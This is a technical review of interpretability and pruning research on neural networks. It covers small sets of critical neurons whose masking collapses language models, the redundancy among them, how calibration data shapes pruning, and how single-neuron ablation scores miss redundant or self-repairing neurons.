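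### Three neurons in a language model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found far smaller sets in language models. They first scored each neuron by how much its activation changes when noise disturbs the input:

Imp(s) = (1/K) Σ | A_s(x) − A_s(x + αε) |

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the input text, ε is random noise, α is the strength of the noise, and A_s is the activation of neuron s. The sum runs over K noisy copies of the text. Qin and colleagues used K = 100 and α = 5. The score doesn't depend on the model's output, so a high value alone is not evidence that a neuron contributes to the prediction.

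That evidence comes from the second stage. Starting at the top of the ranking, Qin and colleagues set more and more neurons to zero until perplexity on a 30-token text had risen at least tenfold. Across 21 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 neurons, with a median of 5. The table shows how masking those neurons affected the models on a larger sample of text from Wikipedia.

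| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.7 | 1.58 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The paper's abstract links a perplexity rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-parameter model, but that figure is for Gemma-7B. In Qwen2.5-72B, perplexity rose about 2,200-fold.

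"Collapse" therefore covers very different outcomes. A Llama 3 model that gave each of its 128,256 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 128,256. A perplexity in the millions is worse than guessing, so the damaged model must be concentrating probability on wrong tokens. Qwen2.5-32B got much worse but remained far better than guessing, and even masking 1,000 neurons raised its perplexity less than a hundredfold.

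Qin and colleagues also ranked neurons by the size of their activations and by the size of their gradients. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, masking the top 1,000 neurons from either ranking raised perplexity only modestly. Gradient scores did best in the comparisons with single-neuron ablation, but they can fail for neurons that matter mainly as a group.

### The set is critical, but its members are not

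For two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues masked every possible subset of the four neurons they had found.

| Neurons masked | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The set is critical in both models, but no single neuron in it is. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so the change in loss can be calculated from the same figures. In the smaller model, masking each neuron alone raises the loss by 0.031, 0.021, 0.027 and 0.011, a total of 0.09, while masking all four together raises it by 11.4.

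Single-neuron ablation might still rank these four above most others. Masking ten random units elsewhere in the feed-forward layers raised perplexity by about 0.002 on average, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 for each of the four. But the single-neuron scores don't show how much perplexity rises when all four are masked together. Shapley values calculated for just these four neurons divide that 11.4 increase almost equally, with 2.8 to 2.9 for each.

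In the smaller model, any one of the four neurons is enough to keep perplexity below 25, so they look more like backups for one another than parts of the tightly coupled circuit that Qin and colleagues use to explain the collapse. If each neuron depended on the others, as they propose, removing one should disable the rest. The table does support their other suggestion, that the remaining neurons can partly compensate for a missing one.

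The subset test covers only sets of four. The set of 45 in Qwen2.5-32B could include neurons that don't contribute to the collapse, because the search adds neurons in order of their scores and never tries dropping one.

### What exactly did they remove?

Qin and colleagues say Qwen2.5-72B has more than 1.1 billion neurons. The model has 80 layers with 29,568 hidden feed-forward neurons in each, or about 2.4 million, so their total must count something else. They identify a neuron only by a layer and an index, and don't explain the total in the paper or its appendix. In their conference slides, they describe the critical neurons as a share of the model's parameters, but three out of 72 billion is about 0.04 in a billion, and the share in the paper is 2.6 in a billion.

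For both Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-72B, the implied total is between 165 and 170 times the number of values that the layers' weight matrices output for a single token. Qin and colleagues may therefore have counted each output once per token position, although their standard text had only 30 tokens. Without this repetition, Qwen2.5-72B would have about 6.9 million units, and three of them would still be a tiny share.

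The location of the critical units matters more than their number. Most are in the down_proj matrices of the first or last few layers. The feed-forward part of these models has two other weight matrices, gate_proj and up_proj, which produce the values of the hidden neurons. down_proj combines these values into an output. A critical unit there is presumably one coordinate of that output, to which every hidden neuron in the layer can contribute. The model adds the output to its residual stream, the running total that carries information about each token from layer to layer.

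Masking units in the other two matrices did less damage, but more than Qin and colleagues suggest. In Llama-3.2-1B, masking the top 10 raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6, and masking the top 1,000 raised it to 307. The latter is a 17-fold increase, well above the tenfold threshold the paper uses elsewhere to define collapse, yet they call the effect mild.

In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues described *massive activations*, extremely large values that persist at fixed positions across a language model's layers. In 2025, Mengxia Yu and colleagues described *super weights*, single weights in down_proj whose removal can severely damage a model. Each output of down_proj is a sum of weights multiplied by hidden activations, so one large weight acting on one large activation can make a single output enormous. The residual stream carries that output to later layers. A super weight may therefore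 cause a massive activation, in which case the critical unit would be the coordinate where the activation appears.

In their slides, Qin and colleagues note the match with super weights. If removing one weight can break a model, masking the unit it feeds should break it too. But masking any one of the four units in Llama-3.2-1B didn't do much damage. That model may have no super weight, or the two effects may be only partly related.

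Qin and colleagues argue that their units are not merely outliers in scale, because the collapse is the same at 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision. This rules out rounding errors but not outliers in scale, since a very large activation would be just as large at each precision. Their score also favours units with large activations, because it measures the absolute change in activation.

Another of their experiments suggests that size matters a great deal. They multiplied the activations of the seven critical units in Llama-3.3-70B by different factors:

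| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3.85 million |
| −1 | 25.8 |

Reversing the sign of every critical activation did far less damage than setting them all to zero. If these neurons mattered mainly for the direction they push the prediction, reversing them should do at least as much damage. The prediction seems to depend mostly on these activations being large, whatever their sign.

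One possible reason is that each layer divides the residual stream by its overall size before using it. Removing a very large coordinate would then make all the others larger, while reversing its sign would leave the overall size about the same. Qin and colleagues checked whether this normalization changed and report exactly zero change in every layer. That is implausible for any quantity that depends on the masked activations, so their check neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

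### Models that see and write

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ran similar tests on two models that describe images. They scored each unit by

I = average of |gradient|^α · |activation|

With α = 1 this is the absolute value of gradient times activation, and with α = 0 it ignores the gradient. They set α to 1 for the model InstructBLIP and to 0 for LLaVA. They ranked units using 300 images from each of ten categories. They counted a model as collapsed when one more step of masking raised perplexity at least tenfold and its descriptions no longer matched the images.

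LLaVA collapsed after losing four down_proj units or five gate_proj units. The same four down_proj units caused the collapse in all ten categories, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of its 32-layer language model. The units were ranked only by activation size, the kind of score that had failed in the larger models Qin and colleagues tested. Such sets can therefore be found without the noise test, and the result fits the idea that critical units tend to have very large activations.

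In InstructBLIP, between 1,000 and 14,400 down_proj units had to be masked, depending on the category. The largest of these sets is 11% of the language model's 131,072 down_proj outputs. Lu and colleagues describe even sets of this kind as a tiny fraction of the model's parameters, but it is fairer to compare them with other units.

They conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust. The different rankings could also explain the result, because multiplying by the gradient can lower the score of a unit that does little damage alone. Ranking InstructBLIP's units by activation size would help separate the two explanations.

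Random controls are especially important with sets this large. In two footnotes, Lu and colleagues report that masking equal numbers of random units had a negligible effect in repeated trials, but they give no figures. This is plausible for LLaVA, since four random units out of 131,072 should rarely matter. For InstructBLIP, the size of the difference between masking top-ranked units and masking random ones would show how much the ranking adds.

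Damage also began before the collapse. As Lu and colleagues masked LLaVA's first four gate_proj units, a score for how well its descriptions matched the images fell from 31 to 21, while perplexity stayed stable. Masking the fifth raised perplexity by three orders of magnitude. Judged by perplexity alone, masking the first four would have looked nearly harmless.

The parts that process images failed differently. Lu and colleagues had to mask 17% to 30% of the units in LLaVA's vision encoder before the model's descriptions stopped matching the images. Even then, perplexity rose no more than about fourfold, and the model could still write.

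### Small sets that preserve a behaviour

All of these experiments look for neurons a network can't do without. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also asked which neurons are enough on their own. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They examined hidden feed-forward neurons and counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units.

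Their measure of the behaviour, m, is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, kept the top k as a candidate set C, and tested it on 40 other pairs. To ablate a neuron they replaced its activation with its average. Two ratios describe the result:

Faithfulness = [ m(only C kept) − m(all ablated) ] / [ m(intact) − m(all ablated) ]

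Completeness = [ m(only C ablated) − m(all ablated) ] / [ m(intact) − m(all ablated) ]

Each m is an average over the test sentences. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1, because keeping it preserves the whole effect, and a completeness of 0, because removing it leaves none. Suppose m is 4 in the intact model and 0 with every neuron ablated. If keeping only C gives 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95, and if ablating C gives 0.2, completeness is 0.05. (This completeness is unrelated to the property of integrated gradients with the same name.)

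About 200 neurons, out of 458,752 at each token position, came close to perfect on both ratios, so they were almost sufficient and almost necessary for choosing the verb form. Arora and colleagues found them with a version of relevance propagation that treats each nonlinear step as fixed at its value for the current input. This method needs one backward pass and found smaller sets than integrated gradients did with ten.

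The choice of unit mattered even more. With integrated gradients, sets of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good sets of down_proj outputs. The outputs that caused collapse in Qin and colleagues' experiments are thus a poor unit for describing how a model makes a particular choice.

The 200 neurons are sufficient in a limited sense. Arora and colleagues ablated only feed-forward neurons in this test, so the attention layers could still carry information from the subject to the verb. Their measure also compares just two words. A model could give "have" a much higher probability than "has" and still give a third, meaningless token the highest probability. Averages over sentences can also hide failures on individual ones.

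### Do critical neurons carry the answer?

Masking three neurons can stop a model from saying that Paris is the capital of France even if some of them don't carry that fact. For example, suppose the output is g × c, where neuron g has the same activation for every question and neuron c's activation depends on the answer. Removing either neuron reduces the output to zero. Gradient times activation gives each neuron a score equal to the full output, and the Shapley value gives each half of it. The network depends on both neurons equally, but only c carries information about the answer. Replacing each neuron's activation with its activation from a question with a different answer would distinguish them, because only c's would change.

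The critical units that Qin and colleagues found look much more like g. They searched one model using 16 texts in five languages, on subjects including polar bears, Wall Street and Albert Einstein, and report finding the same three units every time. The seven units they found in Llama-3.3-70B were also critical in earlier models of the same family. Masking them in Llama-3-70B raised perplexity from 4.35 to 33 million.

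Llama-3.3-70B answered five unrelated questions with the same string of backslashes when those seven units were masked. In another 70-billion-parameter model, "Paris" remained the most likely answer when one of three critical units was masked (probability 0.74) and when two were masked (0.46). When all three were masked, 30,697 other tokens were more likely than "Paris". This pattern does not link the units to France in particular.

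Scores on standard tests are no better evidence of lost knowledge. Three models of about 70 billion parameters fell to zero on all seven tests, including a science test with four options per question. Guessing would get about a quarter of those questions right, so a score of zero means the models had stopped giving valid answers, and we can't tell from the scores whether they still had the knowledge.

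When Arora and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers individual questions, the same 12 general-purpose neurons appeared for every dataset and at many token positions. They excluded these neurons by hand because always-active neurons seemed to offer no information about a specific task. An importance ranking had put both general-purpose and task-specific neurons near the top.

Ghorbani and Zou used a similar approach to find filters that matter for particular classes. They excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then ranked the rest by their effect on one class. Removing the top 20 filters for carousels lowered accuracy on carousels to 8%, while removing the top 20 by conductance lowered it to 40%. In all four classes they examined, removing the top 40 severely damaged recognition of the class but left overall accuracy intact. This is better evidence that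 the filters have a specific role, because a general breakdown would have harmed the other classes too.

Damage to a language model can also be selective. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, disabled negative inputs to the activation function in a small group of neurons, and the extra errors were concentrated on words that hold a sentence's grammar together. This links the neurons to grammar, but not to any particular sentence.

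Arora and colleagues came closer to identifying neurons that affect the content of an answer by changing activations instead of just removing them. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful, including two for Texas. Suppressing those two made the model name the capital of a different state, so the damage was specific to Texas and the model could still answer this kind of question. The test was lenient because they chose the neurons by hand and could choose how strongly to change each group.

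They also varied the activation of a single neuron across 50 questions of this kind. In most of them, this was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". One neuron can therefore have a clear and consistent effect on the output. But because the same neuron did this for many different states, it appears to help the model answer with a capital rather than represent any particular capital.

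## Are the bottom-ranked neurons redundant?

A trained network can usually lose some of its lowest-ranked neurons, and sometimes more than half of them, with little damage. This is weaker evidence that those neurons are redundant than it seems, because image networks recover almost as well after retraining when the removed filters are chosen at random instead of by rank. Pruning can also remove most of a language model's ability in mathematics while barely changing its scores on general knowledge.

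### What counts as success

Pruning directly tests whether the lowest-ranked neurons are redundant. An engineer scores the neurons, deletes a fraction from the bottom of the ranking, often retrains the remaining network, and measures performance again.

If performance holds immediately after the deletion, the deleted neurons were redundant as a group, at least on the test data. If it recovers only after retraining, the network has learned to function without them, and other neurons may now do what they did. If an engineer instead deletes one neuron at a time and recomputes all the scores after each deletion, stable performance shows that the network had many neurons it didn't need, but not that the original ranking had identified them.

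Sapkota and Bhattarai (2023), in *Importance Estimation with Random Gradient for Neural Network Pruning*, used the strictest version of the pruning test, ranking neurons only once and not retraining the network. They scored neurons in image networks by gradient times activation, but in some runs they replaced the gradient at the output with random numbers before passing it back through the network. These rankings worked about as well for pruning as those based on the true gradient. A low score therefore seems to mean that a neuron has little influence on the output in any direction, not only toward the right answer.

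### Scores change as neurons are removed

Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017), in *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, compared three ways of choosing which neuron to delete: single-neuron ablation, which they call brute force, a first-order estimate of the ablation's effect, and a second-order estimate. They used networks that classified handwritten digits and had 100 hidden neurons in one or two layers.

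When Sharma and colleagues ranked the neurons once and deleted them from the bottom up, the error began to rise almost immediately with all three methods, even brute force, which measures each neuron's effect exactly. When they recomputed the brute-force scores after every deletion, they could remove almost 60% of the neurons from the one-layer network and up to 40% from the two-layer network without much loss. The second-order estimate did better than the first-order one, but both were worse than brute force.

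The reported starting accuracies, 99.8% and 100%, are implausibly high for such small networks on digits they weren't trained on. The test may have included training images. If so, the bottom-ranked neurons might be less dispensable on new images.

Sharma and colleagues also found neurons that seemed to cancel each other's effects. They trained a network with 20 hidden neurons to compute the cosine function and pruned it with the second-order method. The error rose sharply after a few deletions, then fell back to about zero after the sixth, apparently because the first neurons deleted had been offsetting others that were now gone too.

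Suppose two neurons, d and e, always have activation 1, and the output includes the term 5d − 5e. Deleting either one changes the output by 5, so both look important, but deleting both changes nothing. This is the opposite of two neurons that can each replace the other. Brute force with rescoring can miss a cancelling pair because it never chooses d or e while a less harmful deletion is available. The networks may therefore have had more removable neurons than Sharma and colleagues found.

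Rankings in language models seem to change more slowly. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned attention heads and feed-forward neurons from instruction-tuned Llama 3 models. They then rescored the surviving units and compared the new order with the old one within each layer. The rank correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 after they removed 10% of the units, but only 0.69 to 0.77 after they removed half. Units near the top or bottom mostly kept their places, while those in the middle moved most. A single ranking may therefore be adequate for light pruning, but it becomes less reliable as more units are removed.

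### Comparing low-ranked neurons with random and top-ranked ones

If a network still works well without its bottom-ranked neurons, the ranking may have correctly identified redundant neurons, or the network may be able to lose almost any neurons. ElAraby, Wolf and Carvalho (2020), in *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming*, tested these explanations by removing equal numbers of low-ranked, random and top-ranked neurons from each layer.

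The scores come from a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver gives each neuron a score between 0 and 1 for how much of its activity must remain. The aim is to lower as many scores as possible at once while the network still correctly classifies a small set of images, usually ten. Unlike single-neuron ablation, this accounts for the effect of removing many neurons together.

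The table shows accuracy after pruning, averaged over three trained networks. Only VGG-16, the largest, was retrained before testing, for one pass through the data.

| Network and images | Removed | Intact | Low-ranked removed | Random removed | Top-ranked removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network, clothing | 60.8% | 88.9% | 86.9% | 38.3% | 16.6% |
| LeNet-5, digits | 17.2% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 56.9% | 38.6% |
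| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 9.9% | 72.2% | 67.7% | 50.1% | 27.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, retrained | 36% | 83.9% | 85.3% | 85.0% | 83.3% |

In the smaller networks, the ranking clearly separated neurons that the network could lose from those it couldn't. On clothing images, removing the lowest-ranked three fifths of the neurons reduced accuracy by only two points. But removing low-ranked neurons wasn't always harmless. LeNet-5's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 4.5 points after the lowest-ranked tenth of its neurons were removed.

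One random control isn't enough for such a comparison. For LeNet-5 on digits, the accuracy after random removal had a spread of 36 points around its average, so some random choices must have done far more damage than others.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *NISP*, compared low-ranked neurons with random ones but didn't try removing top-ranked ones. They scored the neurons in the last layer before the classifier by how useful they were for telling the classes apart, then passed the scores down through the network:

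sⱼ = Σᵢ |wⱼᵢ| · sᵢ

Here wⱼᵢ is the weight from neuron j to neuron i in the next layer. A neuron scores highly if it has strong connections to high-scoring neurons in that layer. Below the last layer, the formula does not use activations, so a neuron that is never active can still score highly.

Yu and colleagues removed half the neurons and filters in several image networks, choosing them from the bottom of their ranking or at random. They also trained networks of the reduced size from scratch. The networks pruned by ranking lost the least accuracy at first, recovered fastest, and ended with the highest accuracy. A small digit classifier finished 0.02 points below its original accuracy.

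A pruned network can keep similar accuracy and still give different answers. The pruned versions of AlexNet, a larger image classifier, lost at most 1.43 points of accuracy after retraining, but Yu and colleagues found that a pruned AlexNet and the original chose different classes for 14.1% of the images. Retraining alone could explain some of those changes, because an unpruned network would also change some of its answers if it were retrained. Without a comparison with a retrained, unpruned network, we can't tell how many of the changes came from removing neurons.

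### Retraining can hide a bad choice

The VGG-16 results of ElAraby and colleagues show why retraining makes redundancy hard to judge. After one pass of retraining, the network without its top-ranked neurons was only 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the intact one. By that standard, the top-ranked neurons were almost as dispensable as the others. Retraining may have compensated for their loss, or the ranking may have been worse for VGG-16, because ElAraby and colleagues had to score each layer separately with a small auxiliary network. They give no accuracies from before retraining that would distinguish between these explanations.

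In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) studied the effect of retraining on a larger scale. They pruned a version of VGG-16 that classified ImageNet photographs with 69% accuracy. They removed the same fraction of filters from every layer, starting with the last filter layer, and retrained the network briefly after pruning each layer. They then trained the whole network for 12 more passes through a tenth of the data.

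| How filters were chosen | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| Lowest average activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% |
| At random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| Smallest gradients | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% |

Only weight size beat random choice at every level, by about two points. With all the training data, the difference at 50% shrank to 0.6 points (67.6% compared with 67.0%). In ResNet-50, random choice did slightly better than weight size in every comparison.

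A score designed for a particular set of classes did no better than random choice. Mittal and colleagues pruned VGG-16 for use on 52 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, ranking filters by the size of their gradients on images from those classes. With 75% of the filters removed, accuracy on the 52 classes was 65.5% using this ranking and 69.2% using random choice.

Mittal and colleagues conclude that the networks recover because they are plastic (the remaining filters can learn to replace the missing ones), not because the ranking is sound. Their results support this for the scores they tried. But they didn't test gradient times activation, which usually predicts the effect of removal better than weights, activations or gradients alone. A ranking that is little better than chance will do about as well as random pruning, even in a network where the choice of filters matters a great deal.

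Mittal and colleagues also report that random pruning usually did no more *immediate* damage than ranked pruning, except in the first four layers. This seems to contradict ElAraby and colleagues' results for smaller networks. One likely reason is that Mittal and colleagues retrained between layers, so they measured the damage from pruning one layer at a time. ElAraby and colleagues removed neurons from all layers at once, so errors in one layer could add to errors in the next.

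Good performance after enough retraining shows that the network had more neurons than it needed, but it is weak evidence about *which* neurons were unnecessary. Retraining can't always make up for removing the wrong parts, as Chen and colleagues found when they removed the largest weights. But in most of these experiments, the practical benefit of a good ranking is that the pruned network needs less retraining.

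### The neurons that remain may not have done the work

Even without retraining, a pruned network can produce the same output in a different way. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) examined methods that search for the smallest set of neurons that preserves a network's response to one image. Earlier researchers had treated this set as the critical path through the network, but Khakzar and colleagues found that it could include neurons whose activation for that image was zero before pruning.

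A two-neuron example shows how this happens. Let the output be s + t, where s has an activation of 1 and t is a later neuron that s suppresses:

t = ReLU(1 − s)

In the intact network t is 0, so the whole output of 1 comes from s. Removing s raises t to 1, and the output stays at 1. A pruning method could therefore keep t and discard s, even though only s contributed to the original output.

Khakzar and colleagues built a greedy algorithm to show how severe the problem can be. It removes only active neurons, each time choosing the one with the lowest gradient times activation. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until 10% of the neurons remained. About 69% of the remaining neurons had originally been inactive.

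That figure is a demonstration, since they designed the algorithm to keep inactive neurons. They also tested a published method that puts an adjustable gate on each neuron and looks for a solution with few open gates. About 8% of the neurons it selected had been inactive when every gate started fully open, and the share was higher when the gates started at random values. The usual version of the method is much less affected, but its result still depends on the gates' starting values, which are unrelated to the neurons' contributions.

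They recommend selecting neurons by gradient times activation or integrated gradients in the intact network, because both give an inactive neuron a score of zero. They also argue that an inactive neuron's Shapley value is zero, but their proof considers one layer at a time and holds the layers below fixed. If the calculation includes both s and t from the example, each gets a Shapley value of 0.5, since either can produce the output alone. Whether t contributed depends on whether we are asking what the network did on this image or what it could have done without s.

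### How much can a language model lose?

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues pruned feed-forward neurons from four Qwen2.5 models specialized in mathematics or programming. They scored each neuron by its average activation on the model's own task minus its average on question answering and conversation, divided by its standard deviation. They removed the same share of low-scoring neurons from every layer. The table gives each model's accuracy on its own task, with accuracy after retraining on that kind of task in brackets.

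| Neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 62.8% |
| 5% | 93.3% (93.1%) | 82.5% (82.6%) | 81.7% (82.9%) | 47.6% (48.8%) |
| 10% | 92.2% (92.6%) | 82.1% (82.2%) | 79.3% (82.3%) | 45.1% (50.6%) |
| 20% | 85.7% (88.3%) | 68.9% (74.4%) | 65.9% (78.1%) | 32.9% (44.5%) |
| 35% | 57.9% (73.8%) | 22.4% (51.3%) | 43.3% (68.3%) | 6.7% (31.1%) |

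Siam and colleagues report that performance falls much faster once more than 15% to 20% of neurons are removed. The mathematics models fit that pattern, but the small programming model's score dropped 15 points after the first 5% were removed and never recovered. Each programming result comes from one run on 164 problems, so small differences mean little, but a 15-point drop is about 25 problems.

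The ranking passed both controls. Removing random neurons did more damage than removing the bottom-ranked ones at every level, and removing the top 10% reduced accuracy on the model's own task to zero. But removing the bottom-ranked neurons changed the models' conversation and answers to general questions more than the other two kinds of pruning did. This is unsurprising, because a neuron gets a low rank when it is more active on those tasks.

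Removing neurons also caused another kind of damage that accuracy did not measure. After losing 30% of its neurons, the larger mathematics model still solved 68.7% of the problems, but 99.7% of its responses fell into endless repetition. It often gave a correct answer and then failed to stop. Retraining reduced the share of endlessly repetitive responses to 22.8%.

### The calibration data can decide what survives

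Most neuron scores for language models depend on a small sample of text, called calibration data. A neuron that matters only for a rare skill can easily score low on such a sample. Suppose removing one neuron raises the loss by 0.01 on every text, while removing another raises it by 0.5 on 1% of texts and has no effect on the rest. The second neuron's average effect is 0.005, so it ranks lower. A random sample of 32 texts has a 72% chance of containing none of the texts it affects.

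Salim and colleagues used samples of this size. They ranked units by a first-order estimate of the effect of removing their weights, computed on school mathematics problems, passages from books, or both. The table shows scores after they removed 10% of the units without retraining.

| Calibration data | School mathematics | General knowledge and science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
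| *No pruning* | 72.3% | 54.5% | 76.4% |
| Mathematics problems | 70.8% | 51.1% | 70.9% |
| Both | 67.5% | 50.8% | 73.5% |
| Books | 18.7% | 50.5% | 70.2% |

The choice of text barely affected the model's general knowledge, but it determined whether the model could still do mathematics. Many units that looked redundant on books were not redundant on mathematics problems.

Retraining didn't repair this. Salim and colleagues took the model calibrated on books and trained it to imitate a larger model, using about 1.5 million tokens of text. Its mathematics score fell slightly, to 15.6% after training on mathematics problems and 16.8% after training on general instructions. Longer training might have helped, but with limited retraining, the choice of units mattered far more than it did in Mittal and colleagues' image networks.

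They conclude that following instructions is the first ability to fail under pruning. In a separate experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model, removing 30% of the units lowered the instruction-following score from 0.74 to 0.41, while knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly. But one model in the table could still follow most instructions after losing most of its ability in mathematics, so the order of failure also depends on the calibration data.

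A failure to respond properly also doesn't explain most of the drop in math performance. When Salim and colleagues removed half the units, their test for repetitive text flagged about 30% of the wrong answers on average. It classed the other 70% as coherent mistakes, though some of those may have been other kinds of nonsense, because the test doesn't check meaning.

Average scores can hide how much the choice of calibration data matters. *GRASPrune* (2026) calibrated its ranking of units in LLaMA-2-7B on three collections of text, and average accuracy on common-sense and science questions ranged only from 59.4% to 62.1%. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) removed individual weights rather than neurons. At 60% removal, average accuracy on two sets of common-sense and science questions varied by only 2.85 points across four kinds of calibration data, but the mathematics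 score was 52.2 with mathematical text and 14.5 with ordinary web text.

More calibration data doesn't necessarily help. In *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026), performance improved as the sample grew from 1 to 15 examples and then levelled off. *NIRVANA* (2025) found that more examples didn't reliably help, and that one well-structured, factually correct text gave notably worse results than a less polished one. A larger sample makes the scores more stable, but if it contains no mathematics, the scores still can't identify the neurons needed for mathematics.

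*SARATHI* (Behera, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scores neurons from the weights alone, which avoids the problem of choosing a sample. At 15% to 40% removal, its method matched or exceeded earlier ones on general benchmarks. This kind of score can't favour the subject of a calibration text, but it also doesn't account for which abilities the user wants to keep.

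## How can a neuron that matters score near zero?

Removing a neuron can leave the output almost unchanged even though the network uses that neuron. Sometimes several neurons push the output the same way, so losing one makes little difference. In other cases, later parts of the network compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. The best evidence for the first mechanism comes from individual neurons in a language model, while the evidence for self-repair comes mostly from attention heads and whole layers. With either mechanism, a neuron that the network uses can get the same low single-neuron ablation score as one that does nothing.

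### Telling the two mechanisms apart

In the three-neuron example above, removing a doesn't change b, and the output stays the same because b alone is enough to reach the cap. In self-repair, however, removing one neuron changes another. In the earlier pruning example, where the output is s + t and t = ReLU(1 − s), removing s raises t from 0 to 1.

Removing a neuron while holding all the others at their original activations separates the two cases. Removing a still changes nothing when b is held at 1, but removing s lowers the output from 1 to 0 when t is held at 0. Ordinary ablation lets the other neurons recompute, so it gives a score of zero in both cases.

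### Finding neurons that work together

Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that work together, without choosing a behaviour in advance. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on about ten million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text. As in their comparison of scores, they kept the five neurons in each layer with the highest gradient times activation at the last token. They left out the last two of the 32 layers, where importance was spread over more neurons.

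Shilov and colleagues then linked pairs of neurons that made the top five together unusually often. Frequently selected neurons will often coincide by chance, so each pair's count was compared with the number expected from the two neurons' individual frequencies. If two neurons each make the top five on 10,000 of the ten million prompts, for example, they should coincide on about 10 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3. A link required a count at least eight standard deviations above the expected one, or about 35 prompts in this example.

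Shilov and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups. No single setting suited every behaviour, so they ran the algorithm at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 neurons that were in the top five on more than a fifth of all prompts.

Finally, they tested the groups on another ten million prompts, using the tests of necessity and sufficiency described earlier.

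### Six neurons that favour vowels

The six-neuron group for "an" is the clearest case. The full group passed both tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the group, the top prediction is "crucial", with a probability of 0.33, which is ungrammatical after "an".

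Across 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", removing the group changed the probability of the model's original top word by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Removing the group also had little effect on a few prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an", which the model can complete with "example" without those neurons.

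To see how the contribution is divided among the six neurons, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts. They first removed all the other feed-forward neurons in the six layers, except for the four that are active on a large share of all prompts. Then they measured how far the prediction moved from the intact model's prediction. Each of the six neurons is in a different layer, so its layer number identifies it.

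| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest in the group. Adding it alone lowers the divergence by 3.88, but removing it from the full group raises the divergence by at most 0.01. Single-neuron ablation measures only the effect of removal, so it gives the strongest neuron almost the same score as the weakest.

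Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". The neurons contribute unequally, and any of several combinations is enough. Qin and colleagues' subset test found a similar pattern in a small Llama model, where disabling four units broke the model but the damage was severe only after the last one was disabled.

The softmax function can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a model has to choose between vowel-initial and consonant-initial words, and the log-odds of a vowel are −3 plus 2 for each active neuron. With six active neurons, the probability of a vowel is 0.9999. Removing one lowers it to 0.9991, a KL divergence of about 0.0005. Removing all six lowers it to 0.047, a divergence of about 3.05. Each neuron adds the same amount to the log-odds, but when the other five are active, the sixth barely changes the probability because it is already close to 1.

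This may not fully explain the real group. The neuron in layer 14 comes after the other five, so its activation could change when one of them is ablated. The ablations let the remaining neurons recompute, so they can't rule out some self-repair within the group. Holding the later neurons at their original activations would separate the two effects.

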